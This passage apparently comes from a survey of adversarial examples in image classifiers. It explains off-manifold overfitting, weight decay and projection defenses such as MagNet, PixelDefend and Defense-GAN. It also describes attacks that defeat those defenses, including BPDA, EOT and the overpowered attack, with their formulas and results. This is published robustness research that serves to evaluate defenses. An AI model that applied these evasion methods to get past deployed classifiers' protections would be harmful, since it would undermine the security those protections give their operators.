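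Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. When the data lie on a linear subspace, training leaves the off-subspace part of each hidden neuron's weights at its initial value. The network's output therefore has a large gradient off the subspace, which grows with the share of dimensions unused by the data. They also proved that a single off-subspace direction can flip the label of any input on the subspace, although some inputs need a longer step than others. This second proof requires many more unused dimensions than hidden neurons. With 764 unused dimensions, it covers networks of only about three hidden neurons, a limit they attribute to their method of proof.

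### Overfitting that test error cannot reveal

In the linear example, the idle weights multiply zeros on every clean input, so they don't affect test error. If they had size 10 instead of 0.1, a change of norm 0.011 would flip the label, but test accuracy would be the same. This is "overfitting" only in the loose sense that the model has more free parameters than the data can determine, and it need not cause a gap between training and test error.

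*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes the same effect geometrically. A linear classifier's decision boundary is a flat plane that cuts through the data, and it can tilt while still cutting them along the same line. The idle weights in the example tilt it by 70 degrees, which brings it close to the data on both sides. If the data do not vary at all in the direction of the tilt, the boundary can come arbitrarily close to them without changing any clean prediction.

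Real data usually vary a little in most directions, but this barely changes the argument. In an example from Tanay and Griffin, the data are normally distributed, with a million times less variance in the tilting direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. *On-manifold* and *off-manifold* then become matters of degree, and *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) defines them by how much the data vary along each direction.

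A classifier can also overfit in the ordinary sense. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary tilts along low-variance directions to fit a few noisy training points. Unlike idle weights, this mechanism needs some variance in the direction of the tilt and tends to raise test error, so held-out images can reveal it.

### Weight decay as a rival remedy

If idle weights are the problem, weight decay can solve it with less compute than a generative model. Weight decay, also called L2 regularization, adds a penalty on the squared norm of the weights to the training loss, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Fitting the data restores the useful weights, but nothing restores the idle ones. If each step shrinks them by 0.1%, then 5,000 steps reduce their norm from 2.76 to about 0.02, and the unprotected classifier is as hard to attack as the projected one. Melamed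 and colleagues proved that weight decay shrinks the off-subspace gradient in their networks in this way, and that starting from smaller random weights has the same effect.

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derived a simple formula for linear classifiers with two classes of equal size. The average distance from the data to the boundary, counted as negative for misclassified points, is:

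d = ½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

Here i and j are the average images of the two classes, and θ is the angle by which the boundary tilts away from the plane midway between them. Strong regularization pushes θ toward zero, and weak regularization lets it grow toward a right angle if that helps fit the training data. Too much regularization raises the error on clean images.

Whether the remedy works depends on the coordinates in which the penalty applies. In their earlier paper, Tanay and Griffin trained a regularized linear classifier on MNIST images after whitening them, a standard step that rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance. Whitening magnifies the directions in which the data hardly vary, so small weights there correspond to large weights on the original pixels. The classifier had only 1.5% test error, but changes with a norm of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

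Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. With the usual loss functions and no weight decay, the useful weights keep growing as long as training continues, while the idle weights stay the same size. In the limit, the idle weights become a negligible share of the total, and the weakness in the linear example disappears. They accept that leftover initial weights matter in practice, since training always stops at some point, but do not think these weights are the main cause.

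In Haldar and colleagues' model, each cluster of training examples has its own random shift off the subspace. Training adjusts the off-manifold weights to use these shifts as extra clues to the label, which an attacker can imitate. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the ℓ∞ size of the off-manifold change needed to fool the network falls toward zero as the number of unused dimensions grows, while their bound for on-manifold attacks does not. Weight decay helped only slightly in their simulations.

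Their results for the ℓ2 norm are less encouraging for projection. The bounds on the two kinds of attack are of comparable size, so blocking off-manifold attacks might not force the attacker to make a much larger change. Whether off-manifold attacks require smaller changes than on-manifold ones may thus depend on the norm used to measure them.

### Fewer directions, but which ones?

Projection does leave fewer directions, but its benefit is easy to overestimate because it depends on how much weight the classifier puts on the directions removed. In the linear example, projection cuts the number of directions from 784 to 20, a factor of 39, but raises the attacker's required change by a factor of only 2.94. If the idle weights had size 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same projection would raise the required change from 2.89 to 3.0, which is hardly enough to justify using it.

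Random noise makes projection look more effective than it is. Noise spreads evenly over all 784 directions, so after projection it keeps only √(20/784), or about 16%, of its norm. The attack that flips the unprotected classifier's label keeps about 34%, because it is aimed partly at the useful weights. An attacker who knows about the projection can choose a change that lies entirely within the subspace, and projection removes none of it. Tests with random noise or with attacks on the unprotected classifier therefore don't measure robustness against that attacker.

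Projection also doesn't help with inputs that the classifier handles badly on the subspace itself. If an input has a score of 0.3 instead of 3, a change of norm 0.3 is still enough to flip its label after projection. If its score is negative when the right label is positive, it is already misclassified. The rationale depends on the assumption that training has dealt with such cases, because the training data come from the manifold, but it includes no reason to think that training has dealt with all of them.

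### Learning the space around the manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) treats the claim about examples most fully. It models each class as its own k-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space and calls d − k the codimension. An attacker may move any point on a manifold by up to ε, so a robust classifier must be correct throughout the tube of radius ε around each manifold. This tube has d dimensions however small k is, and a higher codimension gives the attacker more directions off the manifold.

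Adversarial training looks for errors in small balls of radius ε around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a fixed number of points n, these balls fill a vanishing share of the tube as the codimension grows. The share is at most of the order of:

(2π / (d − k))^(k/2) · εᵏ · n / V

where V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold. For a large flat patch of 20 dimensions in a space of 784, their bounds imply that covering the tube takes roughly 80 trillion times as many balls as a regular grid needs to cover the patch. The number for the patch depends only on its own dimensions, while the number for the tube also grows with the dimensions around it.

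They then compared an idealized form of adversarial training with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The idealized learner labels inputs correctly within a fixed distance of every training point, but may give any label elsewhere. For two parallel flat patches, it needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbor classifier to be equally robust, or 1,024 times as many when k is 20. The nearest-neighbor classifier does better because, when the training points are dense, the region closest to each one is a long sliver pointing away from the manifold.

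To test this with a real network, they sampled 450 training points from two parallel planes and used PGD training. They could still find adversarial examples within the perturbation limit used in training, and smaller changes were enough to fool the network as they added dimensions. A network trained on 6,498 points was more robust, but still less robust than the nearest-neighbor classifier with 450 points.

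This result supports projection more directly than anything Ilyas and colleagues wrote, since a nearest-neighbor classifier is a crude projection that replaces the input with the closest training image. The same geometric argument applies to an ideal version of Defense-GAN. Let r be the shortest distance from the data to a point equally close to two classes. An input within ε of its own class is at least 2r − ε from every other class. If ε is smaller than r, the closest point on the data manifold must therefore belong to the right class. An exact projection followed by a classifier that is right everywhere on the manifold would then correctly classify every input within ε of the manifold, and would need no training examples from off the manifold.

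The counts are worst cases because they apply to a learner that may behave arbitrarily outside the balls, whereas neural networks extrapolate in somewhat regular ways. The linear classifier in the earlier example has only 764 idle weights to set, so it would need far fewer than trillions of examples. However, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* and concluded that robust models need more training examples than merely accurate ones, and more still as the number of input dimensions rises. They also caution that most of the proofs concern simple artificial distributions.

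### Too much capacity for sparse data

In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) blame adversarial examples on the classifier's size. They argue that networks have grown while the common data sets have not become much larger or more varied. Any realistic set of images is sparse in a space of thousands of dimensions, which leaves a large network unconstrained in most of that space. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test images closely resemble the training images.

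They illustrate this freedom with images that contain no object. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the network's score for a chosen class. Mądry and colleagues had trained the networks with PGD, which constrained them only near real images. The networks assigned the adjusted images to CIFAR-10 classes with 100% confidence, though people would see little but noise in most of them.

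Two facts seemed to count against overfitting as the explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed linear behavior instead, reported that general regularization methods, such as dropout and averaging several models, do not make a network much less vulnerable. Also, an adversarial image that fools one network often fools another. If each network overfitted at random, their errors should differ.

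Galloway and colleagues reply that "overfitting is not always random". Oversized networks trained on the same images by the same procedure may well make the same errors. Galloway and colleagues also say that earlier researchers gave up on weight decay after trying only modest amounts.

Their reply is plausible for networks that learn misleading cues from shared data, as in the model of Haldar and colleagues, but it does not work for the simplest version of the argument, which relies on idle weights. Two classifiers with the same useful weights but different random idle weights would have little in common off the subspace. An attack just strong enough to flip one classifier's label would typically lower the other's score only from 3 to about 2.65. Averaging nine such classifiers would also cut the norm of the idle weights to a third. Random idle weights therefore cannot explain either transfer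 or the poor results of averaging.

Galloway and colleagues want to shrink the classifier's capacity instead of filtering its inputs, using strong weight decay or weights stored with very few bits. Among their small models for telling a 3 from a 7, the one with the highest test accuracy (97.0%) had the lowest accuracy under FGSM (18.8%), while several with 95.8% test accuracy stayed above 80%. Accuracy suffered on larger tasks. A small CIFAR-10 network with strong weight decay and PGD training came within 5.6 points of the robust accuracy Mądry and colleagues had reported, but its clean accuracy was only 56%. When Galloway and colleagues retrained the larger network with much more weight decay than usual, it never exceeded 30%.

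### When the manifold is curved and learned

The linear example is simple because its manifold is flat, but image manifolds are curved. Melamed and colleagues found that a flat subspace needs 153 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance of MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10, far more than the roughly 10 to 25 dimensions estimated for the manifolds themselves. The difference arises because the manifold bends, so a direction that leads off it at one image may run along it at another.

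Some training images do exercise the weights for such a direction, but the classifier is still unconstrained in that direction around images where it leads off the manifold. Weight decay cannot reduce a weight's harmful effect at those images without also reducing its helpful effect at others. Projection could in principle do so, because it removes different directions at different images. Curvature may therefore give projection an advantage over weight decay, although Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when small off-manifold attacks exist on curved manifolds.

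Curvature also makes projection less safe. Projecting onto a flat subspace never enlarges a change to the input, but projecting onto a curved manifold can. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if a point 0.1 from the center moves slightly sideways, its projection moves ten times as far. The center has no unique projection, because every point on the circle is equally close to it. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input inward and then sideways, which turns a small off-manifold change into a large on-manifold one. The risk is small if the attacker's budget is small compared with the manifold's radius of curvature, but nobody knows that radius for photographs.

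The guarantee for an exact projection also no longer holds when the manifold is learned, because the generator's outputs only approximate the real manifold and the search may miss the closest output. When the generator can reproduce part of a perturbation, the attacker can still use directions that an exact projection would have removed.

### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, attacks on an ordinary classifier should change inputs mostly in directions off the manifold. In the linear example, the idle weights account for 88% of the attack's effect on the score. Adding unused dimensions, such as a gray border around every image or a higher resolution with no extra detail, should make the classifier easier to fool while leaving test error about the same. Classifiers with equal test error could therefore differ widely in robustness.

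Weight decay and smaller initial weights should make off-manifold attacks harder but have little effect on attacks confined to the manifold. The remaining on-manifold errors should behave like ordinary test errors and become rarer as the number of training images grows.

If the overfitting argument is right, an attacker who knows everything about a projection defense should need a clearly larger change to fool the defended classifier than to fool the bare one, and the projected image should lie on the learned manifold. If changes as small as those that fool the bare classifier still succeed, then the learned manifold contains directions it should have excluded, the projection magnifies small changes, or the classifier was already vulnerable on the manifold.

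## The case against projection: attacks that defeat it

Critics of projection argue that it makes adversarial examples harder to find without getting rid of them. Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye made this case in 2017 and 2018 by attacking the published defenses, and in 2019 the inventors of Invert and Classify published their own attack. These attacks also test the prediction, based on the overfitting argument, that projection clearly increases how much an attacker must change an input.

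An attacker who faces a purifier g needs to know how a small change to the input x affects the classifier's loss on the purified image g(x). Attackers can calculate this by ordinary differentiation for some defenses, but for others they had to approximate it or bypass the purifier.

### MagNet: one network instead of two

MagNet's autoencoder is a feed-forward network, and its derivatives are as easy to compute as the classifier's. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is:

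∇ₓ L(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Here J_g(x) is the Jacobian of the purifier, the matrix of derivatives of each output pixel with respect to each input pixel. Standard software multiplies the two factors automatically. For an attacker who has the parameters, the autoencoder only adds a few layers to the classifier.

Meng and Chen had conceded this, and relied on keeping the autoencoders' parameters secret. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner got around the secrecy by training 32 autoencoders of their own. They then looked for images that would fool all 32 at once, in the hope that these would also fool the defender's. To make the classifier return a chosen wrong label t, they minimized the sum of three terms:

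- ‖x′ − x‖₂²
- c · Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )
- d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, Rⱼ is the j-th reformer and Z gives the classifier's scores, so the term keeps falling until label t outscores every other label by at least κ with each of the 32 reformers. In the third, Dⱼ is a detector's output and τⱼ is its threshold, and the term stays positive as long as any detector would reject the image. Carlini and Wagner allowed for differences between their autoencoders and the defender's by setting κ to 1 and making their own detectors reject 1% of normal images, whereas MagNet's rejected only 0.1%.

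The attack never used the defender's 16 other autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner measured success on the first 1,000 test images, each with a random wrong label as its target. They also attacked APE-GAN, a similar defense that filters inputs through a network trained to turn FGSM examples back into normal images. That filter is also differentiable, and they attacked it directly, with full knowledge of its parameters.

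| Defense and data | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 change, no defense | Mean ℓ2 change, with defense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet, MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 1.37 |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| APE-GAN, MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| APE-GAN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.67 |

Adversarial examples that fooled 32 autoencoders nearly always fooled ones the attacker had never seen, although Meng and Chen had expected attacks to become harder as the number of autoencoders grew. Networks trained on the same images for the same task evidently share most of their weaknesses, so choosing one of them in secret adds little protection.

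The ratios in the table are all above 1, so the filters did force attacks to make larger changes to the image, but only modestly. Carlini and Wagner had not tuned the attack on MagNet, and they expected that tuning would let it succeed with smaller changes. It is also doubtful that the increase came from removing off-manifold directions. Carlini and Wagner found that APE-GAN's output was farther from the original image than the adversarial example was, with mean distances of 5.8 and 4.3. The filter also made faint lines drawn by the attack more pronounced. It was magnifying the perturbation, which can happen with any projection onto a curved manifold.

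### Obfuscated gradients

The designers of PixelDefend, Invert and Classify, and Defense-GAN knew about attacks on differentiable filters, and all three argued that gradients through their own purifiers were impractical to use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, takes on this argument directly. It distinguishes three ways in which a defense can spoil an attacker's gradients:

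- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, for example because the defense rounds pixel values.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense uses random numbers.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a search of hundreds of steps, in which the derivatives shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

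The designers' experiments often show signs that a defense has this problem. One sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, as happened to Defense-GAN on Fashion-MNIST. Another is an attack that often fails even with no limit on the size of the change, although the attacker could substitute an image of something else. An unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack on Defense-GAN fooled the most vulnerable protected model only 30% of the time. Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling the search had broken the gradients.

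### BPDA: pretend the purifier does nothing

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) starts from a property that every purifier needs. To preserve clean accuracy, it has to return roughly the image it received, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns its input unchanged has the identity matrix I as its Jacobian. Putting I in place of J_g(x) in the chain rule gives:

∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤL(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

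The purifier's derivatives have disappeared from the formula. Combined with PGD, each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the real purifier on the current image xₜ to get g(xₜ).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at g(xₜ), going back through the classifier only.
3. Move xₜ a small step in that direction and bring it back within the budget if necessary.

BPDA's approximation can be useful even though two functions with similar values can have very different derivatives. Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Between 0.25 and 0.35 its output stays at 0.3, so its exact derivative is zero and gives the attacker no direction in which to change the pixel. But raising the pixel from 0.3 to 0.6 also raises the output by 0.3. Over distances larger than the rounding step, the average slope is 1, as BPDA assumes. The approximate derivative is therefore slightly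 wrong but still points the right way. Individual steps are less accurate than with true gradients, so the attack usually needs more of them.

The general form of BPDA works for any part of a network that has no useful derivatives. The attacker keeps the real component in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a differentiable function that behaves similarly. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack on PixelDefend did not work at all when they used the substitute in both passes.

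That probably explains why Ilyas and colleagues seldom fooled Invert and Classify with examples computed on an encoder that imitated its search. They used the encoder in place of the search in both the forward and backward passes, so the attack was computed without the real search's results and could not correct for how the encoder's output differed from them.

### EOT: average over the randomness

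A defense that uses fresh random numbers for every input has no single gradient. If t is one random version of the purifier, the attacker wants a change that raises the loss on average over all versions. Expectation over transformation (EOT) relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

At each step, the attacker runs the defense k times and follows the mean gradient. For a defense that switched off neurons at random, k = 10 was enough to reduce accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Another defense resized and padded images at random. Its paper described an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but EOT reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. If a purifier is random and also lacks useful derivatives, the attacker can compute each of the k gradients with BPDA.

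Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet had already used the same idea. MagNet picks a reformer at random, and the attack sums the loss over 32 reformers, which amounts to averaging over that choice.

### PixelDefend

PixelDefend is unusually well suited to attack by BPDA because its output is guaranteed to stay close to its input. On CIFAR-10, it can change each pixel by at most 16/255. BPDA uses only PixelDefend's output, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that had stopped Song and colleagues.

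Athalye and colleagues' attack lowered PixelDefend's accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9% with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The underlying classifier was 95% accurate on clean inputs. They used a newer version of PixelCNN than the original defense did because a trained copy was publicly available, but this difference is unlikely to account for so large a drop.

Song and colleagues got their best result, 70%, by putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that this combination was no more robust than the adversarially trained classifier alone, which they measured at 47%. This is worse for projection than the fall to 9%, because removing even part of the perturbation should have made the classifier's task easier, however it was trained.

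### Defense-GAN: a perfect projection and the real one

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports two easily confused results about Defense-GAN. The first is for an ideal version that always finds the generator output closest to the input, and the second is for Defense-GAN as it actually runs.

An exact projection leaves every output of the generator where it is, because the closest point on the learned manifold to G(z) is G(z) itself. An attacker who considers only images of the form G(z) can therefore ignore the projection. Athalye and colleagues looked for such an image near a test digit x by minimizing over the latent code z:

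‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a penalty that falls to zero once the classifier returns a wrong label. The gradient passes through the generator once and never touches the search, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The attack took 50,000 steps per digit, less than a minute of computing time, and succeeded on every digit it tried. The mean ℓ2 norm of the change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the same classifier without a defense.

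This result does not depend on approximate gradients or any flaw in how Samangouei and colleagues ran their search. In theory, an exact projection protects a classifier that is right everywhere on the manifold. The attack revealed many points on the learned manifold, close to real digits, where an ordinary MNIST classifier with 99.3% clean accuracy is wrong. With a perfect projection, an attacker needs a change 1.46 times as large as without one, which is a real gain but far less than Defense-GAN's reported accuracy suggests.

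These examples did not defeat the real Defense-GAN, because even when the input is exactly G(z), its search usually returns a slightly different image, which the classifier often labels correctly. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA, which runs the real search on the forward pass and treats it as the identity on the backward pass. This attack succeeded 45% of the time, leaving Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy. In the slides for their conference talk, Athalye and Carlini (2018) listed Defense-GAN on MNIST among their challenges to other researchers and said they had broken it "only partially".

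### The overpowered attack

The inventors of Invert and Classify were among the researchers who met this challenge. Their December 2017 paper, *The Robust Manifold Defense*, had already described what they called an overpowered attack. The 2019 version, with Ajil Jalal as first author, used this attack to break Defense-GAN and to show that Invert and Classify would fail if its search were exact.

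The attack searches for two latent codes, z and z′, that generate nearly identical images with different labels. To see why such pairs matter, suppose an attacker has changed a real image x into x′, with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. The defense replaces x by G(z) and x′ by G(z′), and it rejects any input that is farther than η from its replacement. If it accepts both, the triangle inequality gives:

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η = 2η + ε

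Every attack that changes the label therefore produces a pair of codes whose images are within 2η + ε of each other but get different labels. If no such pair exists, no attack can change the label of an image that the defense accepts. The argument assumes only that the search finds an image within η, so it holds even if that image is not the closest one.

The attack is "overpowered" because it can choose both images freely, while a real attacker must start from a given image and cannot control which code the search returns. Finding a pair of codes shows that the classifier has a weak point somewhere on the learned manifold, but a real attacker may have no way to reach it.

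To find pairs, Ilyas and colleagues turned the limit on distance into a penalty. With d for the allowed distance and C for the classifier's vector of label probabilities, the attack maximizes over z and z′:

‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖² + λ · (‖G(z) − G(z′)‖² − d²), with λ ≤ 0

Whenever the two images drift too far apart, the algorithm makes λ more negative, which pulls them back together. The 2017 test on celebrity faces used a d² of about 2.46, a typical difference of 0.7% of each pixel's range. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs satisfied the distance condition, and the classifier assigned different genders to the two faces in 57% of those. Some of these cases were not clear mistakes, because the two faces often differed in facial hair or around the eyes, and many were ambiguous to human observers as well.

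The 2019 version lists 0% accuracy for Invert and Classify on the face images under the overpowered attack, compared with 70% under ordinary PGD with a budget of 0.05. But according to its text, none of the pairs produced different labels in the complete system, because the search did not recover the codes exactly. The 0% can therefore only describe the classifier behind an exact projection. This agrees with Athalye and colleagues' finding for Defense-GAN that the learned manifold contains errors an attacker could use if the search were perfect.

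A free pair of codes belongs to no particular test image, so it has no correct label and cannot be used to measure Defense-GAN's test accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues therefore required each adversarial image to stay within a fixed distance of a labeled digit from the MNIST test set. This attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% with one setting of the defense and 5% with another, compared with 55% under BPDA.

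The 2019 results were less of a reversal than they seem. When its authors presented Invert and Classify in 2017 as robust against every attack they had run on it, they already suspected that this was partly luck. The inexact search seemed to protect the system, but they wrote that they "would not hope to base its security on the noise" the search introduced. They kept the projection and, as a remedy, retrained the classifier on the pairs the attack had found.

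### How large a change did it take?

How severe a failure the 3% result represents depends on the perturbation budget. Ilyas and colleagues allowed the same change as Athalye and colleagues, who reported that the largest change among their successful attacks was 0.0051 per pixel. If that figure is the ℓ2 norm divided by the 784 pixels, the norm is 0.0051 × 784 = 4.0. If it is the squared norm divided by 784, the norm is √4.0 = 2.0.

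The 2018 paper's per-pixel figures are norms divided by 784, the number of pixels, rather than squared norms divided by 784. The paper gives the mean change that fools the undefended classifier as both 0.0019 per pixel and 1.45 in total, and 1.45 divided by 784 is 0.00185, which rounds to 0.0019. If the per-pixel figure were based on a squared norm, the total would be √(0.0019 × 784) = 1.22. The 2019 version also writes its limit as a norm divided by 784, so the budget was about 4.0 in total.

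A budget of 4.0 is large for MNIST. It is enough to turn sixteen pixels from black to white, and it is 2.8 times the average change that fools the bare classifier. Ilyas and colleagues used norms of 1.5 and 2.5 when they tested their own retrained classifiers. Samangouei and colleagues had included attacks with no limit on size, so Defense-GAN's collapse at 4.0 proves that their reported accuracy of nearly 99% was illusory, but it does not prove that Defense-GAN is as easy to fool as an undefended classifier. A collapse at 2.0 would have come much closer to proving that, because 2.0 is only 1.4 times the average change that fools the bare classifier.

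The anchored attack's larger budget may also explain why it succeeded where the earlier on-manifold examples had failed. Athalye and colleagues looked for the smallest change that flips the label, which leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that a slight error in the search can carry it back across. An attacker with a larger budget can move the image far enough past the boundary that small errors don't return it to the correct side.

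### Can imprecision be a defense?

The real Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy under an attack built specifically for it, and a defender could argue that only the system people would actually run matters. But any protection that comes from errors in the search is unrelated to the reason for projecting. It would also weaken as the defense improved, since a more accurate search is closer to perfect projection, which fails every time.

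The 55% was partly due to a weakness of BPDA. In the linear example of a classifier with 764 idle weights, the correct gradient through an exact projection contains only the 20 useful weights, and an attacker who follows it needs a change of norm 3.0. BPDA treats the projection as the identity, so its gradient contains all 784 weights. Most of each step then goes in directions that the projection erases, and the attacker ends up with a change of norm 8.8.

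Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, worked out a better gradient. At the end of a successful search, the code z* is a minimum of the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖², so the derivative with respect to z is zero there. It has to remain zero when x changes slightly, which determines how z* moves:

dz*/dx = 2H⁻¹Jᵀ

As before, J contains the derivatives of the generated pixels with respect to the code, and H the second derivatives of the squared distance. Inverting H at every step of the attack is expensive, but near z*, where J and H hardly change, the inverse can be written as a sum:

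2H⁻¹Jᵀ = 2α · [ I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + … ] · Jᵀ

Each term corresponds to one step of the search with step size α, counting backward from the last. If α is small enough for the search to converge, the terms shrink, and the last few steps account for much of the gradient. Samangouei and colleagues had argued that an attacker would have to unroll all 200 steps, but the early steps, which caused the difficulty, are the easiest to leave out.

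Chen and colleagues therefore let the search finish, take five steps back uphill from z*, and descend again, differentiating only through those five steps. They choose the largest step size that still leads back to z*, which helps the sum converge quickly. An encoder supplies the starting code to save time, but they do not use its derivatives, which would be too inaccurate. Each update takes about half as much computation as with BPDA.

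They tested the attack on the task of distinguishing 3s from 5s in MNIST, with latent codes of different lengths. The table gives the mean ℓ2 norm of the changes the attack needed to fool Defense-GAN, converted to a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Length of latent code | BPDA | Attack through the search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.80 | 2.88 |
| 16 | 4.62 | 2.82 |
| 32 | 3.57 | 2.79 |

Shorter codes seem to make the defense much stronger under BPDA, as the argument for using fewer dimensions would predict, but the effect nearly disappears with the better gradient. With a short code, the generator cannot reproduce the attacker's image closely, so BPDA's assumption that g(x) ≈ x fails and the attack follows an inaccurate gradient. An evaluation that relied on BPDA would have overstated the robustness gained from shorter codes.

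Chen and colleagues also found that many of the images the projection returned for their adversarial examples resembled no digit. The generator's range therefore evidently includes points far from the real data, which they call holes in the latent space. Penalizing codes atypical of the training distribution during the search did not get rid of these holes.

Even so, they judged Defense-GAN's protection on this task to be comparable to that of adversarial training. This is the best evidence that projection onto a GAN's range provides some protection, and it comes from researchers who were trying to break the defense. But the task is an easy one with only two classes, and nobody had shown Defense-GAN to be effective on CIFAR-10.

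### Attackers who know less

Another reply is that white-box attacks are unrealistic, because a company that runs a classifier does not publish its parameters. Meng and Chen compared the secret choice of an autoencoder to a cryptographic key. But an attacker does not need to guess the defender's autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner knew the classifier's parameters, as Meng and Chen's graybox setting allows, but not those of the defender's autoencoders. They trained similar autoencoders to build their adversarial examples, which still worked at least 99% of the time.

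Some attacks work even when the attacker is oblivious, meaning unaware that a defense exists. Meng and Chen had reported excellent results for MagNet against such attackers. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeated the test with an attack that also penalizes the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. This penalty tends to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. The resulting examples were computed on the unprotected classifier, yet they often got past MagNet while still looking like the originals. The Carlini-Wagner attack failed in the same setting, so MagNet's success against oblivious attackers had depended on which attack they used.

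Defenders sometimes deliberately aim to stop only oblivious attackers. The designers of one denoising filter described their own white-box tests as oblivious because the attacker knew the classifier but not the filter. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2018 evaluation of that filter and another defense, replies that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". An attacker who fails has good reason to find out why, and a widely used defense will not stay unknown for long.

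Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but they suggest that a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit inputs to the system. They reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since a defense that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. The attack on MagNet went beyond this minimum access by using the classifier's parameters, although Meng and Chen had assumed that every attacker would know them. The black-box attacks in Defense-GAN's own Fashion-MNIST tests stayed within the minimum, and they had already reduced the defense's accuracy to about 48%.

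### Newer purifiers and the limits of BPDA

BPDA has become a standard test for purifiers, and it still defeats some of them. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) tested SOAP, a method that cleans an image by adjusting it until the network does better on an auxiliary task. Under BPDA on CIFAR-10, SOAP kept only 3.6% accuracy with one network and 11.3% with another. The same networks had 4.0% and 17.2% without a defense, so the purification apparently didn't help.

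*Keep It Real* (2025) examined purifiers that compress and rebuild an image with a learned model. Many of them are based on VAEs, which makes them close relatives of MagNet. Of the adaptive attacks it compared on ImageNet classifiers, the most effective were plain PGD through the whole system and BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compression. Both were more effective than BPDA with the identity. As with MagNet, an attacker should differentiate through the purifier if possible, and otherwise can often find a better substitute than the identity.

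Some recent evaluations still rely on attacks that treat the purifier as the identity when computing gradients. One is *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a purifier that repeatedly adjusts an image to lower its expected reconstruction error. Its evaluation was otherwise demanding, giving the attacker the classifier, the whole purification procedure and even the random seed, and running up to 200 steps of BPDA. But extra steps cannot correct a gradient that consistently points the wrong way, as Defense-GAN's results with short latent codes illustrate. Robust accuracy measured only with the identity approximation may therefore be too high.

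The approximation is worst for purifiers that change an image substantially. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring filters and JPEG compression barely changed clean images, and BPDA worked well against them. Purifiers based on diffusion models altered the structure of clean images, and BPDA was much less effective against them. The study also found that purification seldom restores the classifier's original response to an image, and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent direction. Withstanding BPDA therefore does not show that a diffusion purifier removes adversarial examples, and attackers have had to develop other gradients to test it.

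## Using the generative model in training or as the classifier

Ilyas and colleagues broke Defense-GAN but still used a generative model to find a classifier's errors, then trained the classifier to stop making them. Other researchers have used generative models to produce extra training images, or have used the generator itself as the classifier. These methods try to reduce the classifier's errors, whereas a filter leaves them in place for an attacker to reach.

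### Retraining on pairs of generated images

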